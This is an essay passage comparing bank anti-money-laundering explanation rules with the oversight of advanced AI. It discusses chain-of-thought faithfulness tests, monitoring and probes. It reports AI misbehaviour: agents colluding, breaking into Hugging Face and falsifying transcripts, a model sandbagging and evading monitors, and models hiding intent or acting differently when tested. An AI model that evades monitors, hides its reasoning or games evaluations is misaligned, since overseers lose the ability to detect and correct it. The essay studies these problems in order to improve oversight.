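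Checking drafts also still takes a lot of work. Suppose a draft contains 30 factual statements, each with a 99% chance of being right, and that the errors are independent. The chance that the whole draft is right is 0.99 to the power of 30, or 74%, so about one draft in four contains a mistake, and it will read as smoothly as the rest. An analyst who finds nothing wrong in the first ten drafts may stop looking. The number of people reading the reports hasn't grown either. Axelsen and colleagues cite figures showing that Danish institutions filed over 80,000 reports in 2023 and that fewer than half received any follow-up.

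### The hint experiment

Someone can check a deposit against an account statement, but nobody can look up the true reason for a language model's answer. Researchers deal with this by creating cases in which they already know the reason. The usual experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B.
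3. Pick out the cases in which the answer moves to B. Nothing else changed, so the hint was probably the cause.
4. Read the chain of thought in those cases and count how many say that the model relied on the hint.

If 200 of 1,000 answers change to B, and the chains of thought for 50 of those 200 mention the hint, the model's faithfulness score is 25%. Models sometimes change their answers at random, so researchers also have to estimate how many would have changed to B without the hint.

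Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran this experiment with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They focused on reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space.

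They also trained models on questions where the hint pointed to a wrong answer and choosing it earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time. In most versions of the test, they mentioned it less than 2% of the time, although nobody had trained them to leave it out.

These models date from early 2025, and developers have replaced them several times since. Other work suggests that the problem is real but varies a lot. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that three reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, were substantially more faithful than models without such training, though it tested only one kind of hint, in which the user suggests an answer. Models also give unfaithful explanations without hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. If a model gives reasons why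 the flooring firm is riskier than the corner shop, and in a separate conversation gives reasons for the opposite, at least one set of reasons can't be what decided the answer. Reasoning models did better but were still not entirely faithful.

Which text the examiner receives also matters. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought and then a final answer, which may contain a tidier explanation. *Lie to Me* mentions evidence that the chain of thought may be the more faithful of the two, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies the same difference in faithfulness in models that anyone can download. A bank that files the final answer and deletes the chain of thought may therefore be keeping the less reliable account.

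A bank could run the hint experiment on its own system without access to the inside of the model. It might take 500 old cases that the system recommended closing, add a line to each saying that the branch manager finds the customer suspicious, and run them again. If 60 recommendations change to "report" and only nine of the stated reasons mention the manager, the bank has learned that a manager's opinion can change the system's recommendations and that the stated reasons usually leave this out.

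One weakness of such tests is that someone must decide what counts as mentioning the hint. A chain of thought might include the professor's preference for B and a plan to check independently, followed by an argument for B on other grounds. A strict judge would call this unfaithful and a lenient one would not, so two teams could report quite different scores for the same model. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites another objection, from Parcalabescu and Frank, that these tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works internally.

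### When the model needs its reasoning

Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, made a more basic objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). A model can follow the hint "the answer is B" without any intermediate steps, so there is no reason to expect its chain of thought to show any. When they used hints that were harder to exploit, so that the model had to work out the answer from them, the chain of thought almost always showed it doing so. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) similarly distinguish between a chain of thought that rationalises an answer and one that the model needs in order to compute it.

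Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, and found that models could still reach the correct answer. If the answer stays the same when most of the reasoning is removed, the model didn't need that reasoning. If the answer changes, the model was using the text, though it may also have relied on things it didn't write down.

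An AI system's written reasoning may be good evidence about one question and poor evidence about another. An agent tracing $78,000 through twelve accounts and 400 transfers will probably have to write down balances and dates along the way, so an analyst can follow them and find any mistake. But the customer's district could make the agent slightly more likely to judge the transfers suspicious without any intermediate steps. The influences of most concern in lending law, such as race or a stand-in for it, are often this simple. An examiner who reads a careful chain of thought about the transfers may wrongly take it as evidence that the agent ignored the district.

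### Why graders should not see the reasoning

Developers of advanced AI read chains of thought mainly to catch misbehaviour, and call a model monitorable if this works. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Monitorability differs from faithfulness. An agent that used both the deposits and the district might mention only the deposits. Everything it wrote would be true, but a monitor looking for discrimination would find nothing.

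Monitoring a model's reasoning can work well. In an early experiment, OpenAI gave an AI agent an unfinished computer program and told it to make the program pass its tests. A monitor that could read the agent's chain of thought as well as its actions was very successful at catching attempts to cheat the tests. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions, but warns that changes in training may remove this advantage.

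Reinforcement learning can make a model's stated reasons unreliable. In this kind of training, a grader scores the model's outputs, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. If the grader also scores the reasons, the model learns to write reasons that score well, whether or not they are the real reasons for its decision.

In an invented example, a bank trains a model to decide which customers to report and gives it one point whenever it matches the analysts' past decisions. The analysts reported too many people from one district. A model that uses the district therefore matches their decisions 85% of the time, while one that uses only deposits matches 80%. The bank then adds a second point for giving any reason on an approved list, which includes deposits but not districts.

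| What the model does | Average score for decisions alone | Average score with the point for reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the district and says so | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Uses the district and writes about deposits | 0.85 | 1.85 |
| Uses deposits and writes about deposits | 0.80 | 1.80 |

Without the extra point, training encourages the model to use the district but not to hide this, so the bank has some chance of finding out from the text. With the extra point, the model scores best by using the district and writing about something else. The bank added the point to get better reasons, but it rewards misleading ones. The bank would have done better to correct the past decisions.

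In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a coding agent for thoughts about cheating. The agent cheated somewhat less at first, but it also learned to cheat without revealing its intention in its chain of thought. Human analysts face similar pressure when an examiner criticises the wording of their files.

OpenAI has since turned the principle into a guideline. On September 28, 2026, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a first set of practices for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one of them is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Monitors can still read it and alert people, but their findings should not affect the score.

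The guideline removes one incentive to write misleading reasons, but it can't make the reasoning complete. Anthropic's models left out the hints even though no grader had penalized mentioning them. A bank that follows the guideline can't use the chain of thought to train the model to reason as its compliance officers would like, but it can grade the finished narrative, preferably on facts it can check.

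### A model that became harder to monitor

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, and said it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the technical documentation, which describes "a substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought than Sol had, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors in certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text. It concluded that the risk may be largely limited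 to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits METR's argument about when the chain of thought is informative. However, the documentation quoted by The Stack reports that Astra is less monitorable than Sol at most output lengths, so the decline isn't confined to short answers.

OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade its monitors. In other tests, Astra behaved better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but undetected misbehaviour poses the same problem here as undetected laundering does for banks. If the flags came from monitors that read the chain of thought, a model that reveals less there will get fewer flags for the same behaviour. To work out how much of the improvement is real, OpenAI would need evidence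 that doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. OpenAI similarly wrote that the results underscore the need for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

Design choices may make future models even harder to read. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, an architecture that runs information through the same layers repeatedly. Such a model can do more computation between one written word and the next. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until people could no longer read the models' reasoning at all. One of the experts, Daniel Kokotajlo, wants an industry-wide standard on monitorability to prevent this predicted outcome.

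### What recorded reasoning revealed about an attack

The best recent evidence in favour of reading a model's reasoning comes from an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating why. They had over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

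METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back some data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw couldn't be used. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them joined the attack.

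METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. It found that they had already worked out how to produce the flags within hours, but believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR understands, this check didn't exist. Someone who saw only the break-in would probably guess that the agents wanted to steal the answers, and it would be very hard to identify the agents' false belief about the scorer from their actions alone.

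METR's explanation is useful because it leads to different precautions. If the agents had wanted the answers, OpenAI could have concentrated on guarding the answer keys. METR's explanation suggests OpenAI should also look for impossible tasks in its tests and consider what agents believe about how it scores them. The transcripts also show that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned task, so clearer task instructions might not have stopped them.

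METR could compare an agent's written reasoning with its actions, its messages to other agents and the reasoning of hundreds of other agents, so it did not rely on that reasoning alone. A bank examiner with one SAR narrative has no comparable evidence to check it against. The narrative is also a finished document for an official reader, whereas the chains of thought were working notes for a long and complicated project, and a model is likely to need such notes for that kind of task.

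Even so, the record was imperfect. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they put a lot of effort into working out how to falsify them. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Some messages and activity were missing from the data. The three people studying the record had far too much text to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls often unreliable. They also made mistakes of interpretation. At first they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' project, and they learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

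OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, and it allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of raw reasoning, so outsiders can't check most of the evidence. The agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model. METR might have learned less from the transcripts of a model as hard to monitor as Astra.

### Looking inside the model

Monitors can also use a model's internal activity, the numbers it calculates to produce each word. Nobody can read these numbers directly, but researchers can train a probe, a small model that detects a pattern in them. To build one for the hint experiment, they would collect the internal numbers from several thousand answers, mark which answers had changed because of a hint, and fit a simple formula that separates those answers from the rest. They could then apply the formula to a new answer whose chain of thought doesn't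 mention a hint.

A probe uses a model's internal activity, not its words, so it can point to something the written reasons leave out. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues try to separate what a model believes from what it writes in its chain of thought. If a probe could identify the model's final answer before the model had written any reasons, an examiner would have grounds to suspect that the reasons came after the decision.

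OpenAI already uses probes in its monitoring, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The probes first look for patterns in the model's internal activity. Other models then review its reasoning and tool use, and AI agents can investigate the full transcript. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through this system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay tested all the layers together, so it doesn't show how much the probes contributed, and OpenAI had built the system after learning what the agents did. More convincing evidence comes from September, when a model in training got onto the live internet and the system flagged it within 15 minutes.

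Probes have some of the same faults as banks' monitoring models. A probe finds the kinds of behaviour in its training examples and may miss others. It can also detect information that the model has but didn't use. For example, a probe might detect the flooring firm's district in the model's internal numbers, but this would be expected because the district is in the case file. To find out whether the district affected the recommendation, a researcher would have to alter those numbers, or simply change the district in the file, and see whether the recommendation changed. A bank that rents a language model from an outside company usually can't see the model's internal numbers, so it would have to trust the company's probes or rely on changing the file.

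## Which lessons carry over to explanation duties on advanced AI?

A bank that rents a language model can still change a fact in the case file and see whether the model's recommendation changes. The EU's highest court now accepts something similar as a form of explanation. Other AI rules and practices rely more on what developers write about their own systems, as AML supervision relies on what banks write.

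### Explanations for the person affected

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains two duties to explain, each owed to a different group. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the businesses that use it to interpret its output, and to tell them about its accuracy and known risks. Article 86 covers people affected by a decision. If a lender relies on a high-risk system to refuse the flooring firm's owner a personal loan, the owner can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's high-risk list includes credit scoring but excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A bank's money-laundering model is probably not on the list either.

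The owner may have to wait for an explanation. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and for some systems to August 2, 2028. Article 86 depends on the same list of high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until those duties apply. It also doesn't specify whether the lender must find out what drove the score or may just describe how it used the score.

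EU data protection law already goes further for decisions that a machine makes alone, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) shows. A mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When CK asked for an explanation, the firm replied that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting." It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which seemed to contradict the refusal.

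The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied." A system's complexity does not excuse a firm from this duty. Neither a formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't understand them. But a national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. A firm that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

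A statement about changed data can be more informative than the Shapley shares that many explanation tools produce. In the earlier deposit example, it would distinguish models in which "many branches" had the same share. But the firm still chooses which changes to mention. It could truthfully tell CK that a higher income would have helped without mentioning her address.

CK also had to persist for years over a €10 phone contract, which few people would do. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, but the firm gave her no further information, and the EU ruling came more than five years later.

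### What developers write about their own systems

Developers of advanced AI usually publish a system card with each major model, describing how they trained and tested it. Parts of these cards read like the formulaic narratives in some bank reports. In the *GPT-5* card, OpenAI writes that training teaches its reasoning models to "refine their thinking process, try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes," and it repeats the sentence word for word in the card for a later model, *GPT-5.4 Thinking*. The sentence may be true of both models, but it would also be true of a much less safe one. The test results in a card can be far more useful. For example, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, which a company would be unlikely to report just to look good.

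Companies mostly publish system cards when they release a model, which is too late if something fails during training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company handles severe risks under EU and Californian law, also mainly covers externally deployed models, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested.

In September, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. Unlike a system card, a safety case has to reach a conclusion, so a critic can look for the step in the argument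 that fails. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the proposal. After a team writes its safety case, a colleague from outside the team looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, researchers should rerun parts of the training under altered conditions to find the cause, and the company should publish the findings.

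This is close to what US bank supervisors meant by effective challenge in 2011, and the same evidence would show whether it works. OpenAI could publish how many dissenting reports had led it to change or stop a run. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether dissent is real or a formality. Everyone with a veto also works for the company, and every delay hurts the company. There is some sign that the process matters, since OpenAI reported in November that it had introduced safety cases and had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

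OpenAI's leaders have since suggested extending the idea to the whole industry. Under their proposal, described in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate each time its models are about to pass a set level of capability. The first test would focus on how well people can monitor the model. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the requirement.

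### Outsiders in the building

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for these assessments. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi, describes the terms. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests may have missed. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to test whether models try to undermine their developers' control.

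The assessors have much better access than outsiders normally get, but less than an employee has. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo may speak to. Zvi adds that the assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under a similar rule, a bank examiner couldn't use a teller's statement without the bank's confirmation or independent evidence.

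Apollo Research did win one useful right, which is to publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm an employee's statement, Apollo can report the refusal. By contrast, US bank examiners' findings are mostly confidential, so the public rarely learns what an examiner asked for and didn't get.

Someone also has to decide who employs the assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are only about five frontier developers, and suggests that a government-run system might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. Illinois has legislated for audits. How much its law adds will depend on whether auditors rerun a developer's tests or, as Power's work on auditing would predict, only confirm that the developer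 has a testing policy.

The table compares the main duties and practices against the four conditions for a useful reason.

| | Does the reason match what produced the output? | Can the reader test it? | Does a bad reason have consequences? | Do later results reach the decider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 86 | Not clearly required | Businesses partly, affected people hardly | Regulators can act once the duties apply | Yes, providers must monitor their systems in use |
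| *Dun & Bradstreet* | Required | A court can, the customer only partly | Yes, but slowly | Only if someone complains |
| System cards | Nobody routinely checks | Only some test results, after release | Mostly embarrassment | Sometimes, through incidents |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Experiments look for causes after serious incidents | Staff and auditors can | Leaders can stop a run | Yes, a new problem should trigger a pause |
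| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Apollo will examine part of this | Yes, within the agreed access | Mostly bad publicity | Yes, during the assessment |

The column on consequences is the weakest. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, for severe harms, legal liability would give force to a developer's other duties. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) also combines liability with safety documentation, because courts struggle to assign blame when developers' practices are hidden. TD Bank's records helped assign blame in its case. But liability applies after the harm, and a developer that expects a lawsuit may write its safety case to persuade a judge.

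### How far does the comparison with banks hold?

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that companies renting out the computing power for large AI models should check their customers' identities, as banks do, and report high-risk customers to the government. The scheme would apply above a set amount of computation. A developer could try to evade it by splitting its training among several providers, much as the flooring firm's owner seemed to split cash among branches, so Egan and Heim want providers to cooperate with one another. The scheme relies on checkable facts, such as who the customer is, which makes it easier to carry over from banking than a duty to explain.

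The biggest difference is that an examiner can rerun an AI system. Nobody can replay March with the flooring firm's owner using one branch instead of four, but anyone with access to an AI system can give it the same file with that detail changed. Rare failures are still hard to find, but a tester can automate the search. If a system misbehaves once in 100,000 runs, the tester needs about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. That may be feasible for software, but a bank couldn't ask its analysts to review that many ordinary payments. The tester also needs a reliable way to recognise misbehaviour in each run.

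An AI system may also notice that it is being tested, which an old payment record can't do. Apollo Research reports that its earlier work with OpenAI demonstrated that models' awareness of evaluation affects their behaviour. Suppose a system takes a forbidden shortcut in one real task out of 200, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. An examiner who runs 10,000 tests gets only 100 that resemble real use. The chance that none of them contains a shortcut is

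$$0.995^{100} \approx 0.61$$

So the system will probably pass, and then take about 50 shortcuts in its first 10,000 real tasks. OpenAI's guidelines advise developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set limits above which a run can't proceed, according to The Indian Express.

An error in a shared model also spreads further than an analyst's mistake. An analyst who too readily believes stories about inheritances affects only the alerts that analyst handles. If fifty banks rent a model with the same fault, all fifty will make the same mistake, and comparing their results won't reveal it. But an examiner who finds the fault at one bank has found it at all of them, and the developer only has to fix it once.

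Like banks, AI developers write the records that others use to judge them. OpenAI wants to base its proposed capability levels partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and has published figures for its own models. But InfoCom reports that the figures come from OpenAI's internal code and that outsiders can't verify them.

An outside examiner of an AI company also knows less than the company does. A bank examiner who doesn't understand a monitoring model can at least read the customer's statement. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outsiders who investigated OpenAI's July incident, wrote that the analyses they got from AI agents were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" (quoted in Mother Jones).

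Finally, serious failures may stay hidden. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control." OpenAI may dispute this allegation, but if it is even partly right, anyone who judged the company by its famous incidents missed most of the incidents that occurred. Similarly, a supervisor who read only TD Bank's reports would have missed the unmonitored transfers.

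### Test the explanations, watch the results or bar the system?

One response is to keep explanation duties but test the explanations. Without a stated reason, an examiner has little idea where to look. In CK's case, the explanation was apparently wrong, but because the firm owed her one, she could compare a favourable score with a refusal. The court noticed from that comparison that something was wrong.

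Outsiders can sometimes check a technical explanation too. OpenAI discovered that graders had read models' chains of thought during some reinforcement learning, a practice its later guidelines advise against. The company presented evidence that the grading had not damaged monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examined that evidence and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. The review helped because OpenAI had made a claim specific enough for a competent critic to challenge. As with credit notices, though, the regulator itself would have to choose the test.

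Others would rely on evaluations and incident data instead. An evaluation measures what a system does, regardless of what anyone writes about it, and an incident can reveal a danger that nobody thought to explain. OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face attack not to rely only on sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain its models, and it now monitors frontier models in most settings. It is hard to think of a system card that changed a company's practice as much. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* also asks California to require developers to monitor models for possible serious incidents during training and evaluation.

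Incident counts depend on how closely developers monitor their systems, a problem AML supervisors would recognise. Suppose one developer monitors every run and reports 80 incidents, while another monitors a tenth of its runs and reports six. The second looks safer but may be no better. If regulators punish developers for the number they report, developers will learn to monitor less. A regulator would need to know how much each company monitors before comparing them. For the worst failures, incident data would arrive only after a catastrophe.

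The strictest position is to bar opaque systems from decisions that require real reasons. The CFPB once interpreted US credit law in a way that had this effect in practice. High average accuracy does not help a person who receives an unfair decision. If a court can't establish why a system recommended prison, a defendant who knows that the system is right 95% of the time still can't tell whether this case is among the other 5%. A ban is also easier to enforce than a standard for explanations, and it gives developers a strong reason to build systems that people can understand.

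A ban on opaque models has costs, because such a model might catch a tax fraud that simple rules miss, or approve borrowers whom a scorecard would reject. The human who replaces the model may not know their own reasons, as the stocking and photograph experiments suggest. A ban therefore makes most sense where a wrong reason is itself an injustice and an understandable model does nearly as well, and less sense for choosing which customers an analyst should look at first.

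Companies and agencies could also get around a ban by having a person approve whatever the system recommends. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, criticizes this approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. They defer to bad recommendations, override good ones, and often fail to notice unfairness. The requirement then makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets its makers shift blame to the person overseeing it. Green wants agencies to justify in advance why an algorithm is suitable and to provide evidence that their form of oversight works, subject to public review.

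His critique applies directly to a tired analyst who approves an AI agent's recommendation. It is less damaging where the person has information that the system lacks, as when an analyst phones the flooring firm's owner and hears "several jobs". The legal scholar Johann Laux accepts that human overseers are unreliable, but argues for institutions designed around distrust of them, in which someone also checks the overseers' work. People may also want a human to hear their objection, even if that human is no more accurate than the machine.

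Green's remedy relies on a written justification, which an agency could hire a consultant to write, so his demand for evidence is the important part. A bank could gather such evidence by inserting 100 wrong recommendations into its analysts' work over a month and counting how many they catch. If they catch ten, the bank shouldn't treat their approval as a safeguard.

### A test of predictions

A regulator could combine explanation with testing by asking the developer to state in advance what its system will do and why. An outside examiner would check these predictions on cases the developer has never seen, and if the predictions failed, the regulator would limit how banks may use the system. Scientists similarly give a theory credit for predicting results that its author did not already know.

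In this invented example, a developer sells an AI agent that reviews alerts and recommends that the bank either report the customer or close the case. For each prediction, the examiner writes 400 pairs of case files that differ in only one fact.

| Fact that changes | What the developer predicts | Stated reason | Recommendations that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices explaining the cash disappear | At least 90% of closures become reports | The agent relies on documents | 372 of 400 (93%) |
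| Branch manager calls the customer suspicious | At most 5% of recommendations change | The agent ignores unsupported opinions | 9 of 400 (2%) |
| Customer lives in another district | At most 2% of recommendations change | The agent does not use location | 26 of 400 (6.5%) |
| All the deposits are at one branch | At most 10% of reports become closures | Deposits just under $10,000 are enough | 128 of 400 (32%) |

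The first two predictions hold and the others fail. The district result suggests that the agent does use location, or something in the file that correlates with it. The last failure is just as important, because it shows that the developer misunderstood its own system. Deposits just under the threshold often aren't enough on their own, so a launderer who sticks to one branch has a fair chance of escaping detection. A fluent explanation of the flooring firm's case would not have revealed this, since the firm used four branches.

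The examiner would also run unchanged files twice to see how often the recommendation changes by chance. The sample must be large enough to reveal rare changes.

The predictions must also be hard enough to fail. Suppose the agent closes 95% of alerts. Someone who knows nothing about it and always predicts "close" will be right 95% of the time. If the developer's account of the agent gets 96% right, its advantage over the ignorant guess is

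$$\frac{0.96 - 0.95}{1 - 0.95} = 0.20$$

The developer's account has removed only a fifth of the errors. An examiner could require it to remove more, or choose a set of cases of which the agent closes about half.

Failure should lead to a specific restriction that both sides know in advance. In the example, the agent could keep sorting alerts, but it couldn't recommend closures until the developer had repaired it and passed again with new cases. Analysts would have to decide those alerts without a recommendation to defer to, which partly answers Green's objection. The examiner is more likely to impose a restriction like this than a ban because it is less drastic.

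Apollo's work at OpenAI is the nearest real case. Zvi lists four claims that Apollo will assess, including that training did not encourage models to undermine control and that monitors could detect reasoning behind such an attempt. These claims concern behaviour and its causes, and outsiders will test them. But they are broad, no published figure defines failure, and nothing obliges OpenAI to restrict a model if one proves false.

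### What the test would cost, and how it could become a ritual

Running the agent on a few thousand files would take little effort, but writing realistic files would be slow. The example needs 1,600 pairs, which would take one person about 20 working weeks at half an hour each. If the developer releases a new version every two months, one examiner could not keep up. Examiners could reuse cases across competing systems, or retest only the predictions that a new version is likely to affect, but each shortcut makes it easier for a developer to prepare for the test.

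The test would also hold back some good systems. A developer might build an agent that finds more laundering than any rival but be unable to predict how it treats a single-branch customer, and the agent would fail. Rejecting it seems reasonable if it can close cases on its own, where its mistakes go unseen, but too strict if it only suggests extra customers for analysts to investigate.

A developer under pressure to pass would probably start by writing explanations too vague to fail, such as "The agent gives appropriate weight to relevant evidence." If an examiner accepts that sentence once, it will appear in every later filing. Developers would also learn what examiners like to ask, and after a few years they might train their systems to pass every test about districts and branch managers while another irrelevant fact, such as the customer's surname, went untested. The system itself might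 recognise the examiner's style. Old case files with one altered fact would be harder to recognise than invented ones, though a bank would have to protect its customers' privacy.

An examiner that depends on the developer for its next contract will be tempted to accept easy predictions. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Zvi, recalls outside auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them much more. It would help if the regulator assigned the examiner and charged the developer a fee. The regulator could then publish how many predictions failed and how many failures led to a restriction. If no developer failed for three years, the predictions would most likely have become too easy.

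Even a test run honestly covers only behaviour that somebody thought to predict. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that any list of worrying scenarios will be incomplete, and that developers of frontier AI should expect outcomes nobody could have anticipated. Before July 2026, OpenAI could have filed many predictions about its agents without predicting how they would behave once they found a way to exchange messages. An examiner would therefore need time to look for behaviour that nobody has listed, as METR will be able to do within the one training run it is assessing.
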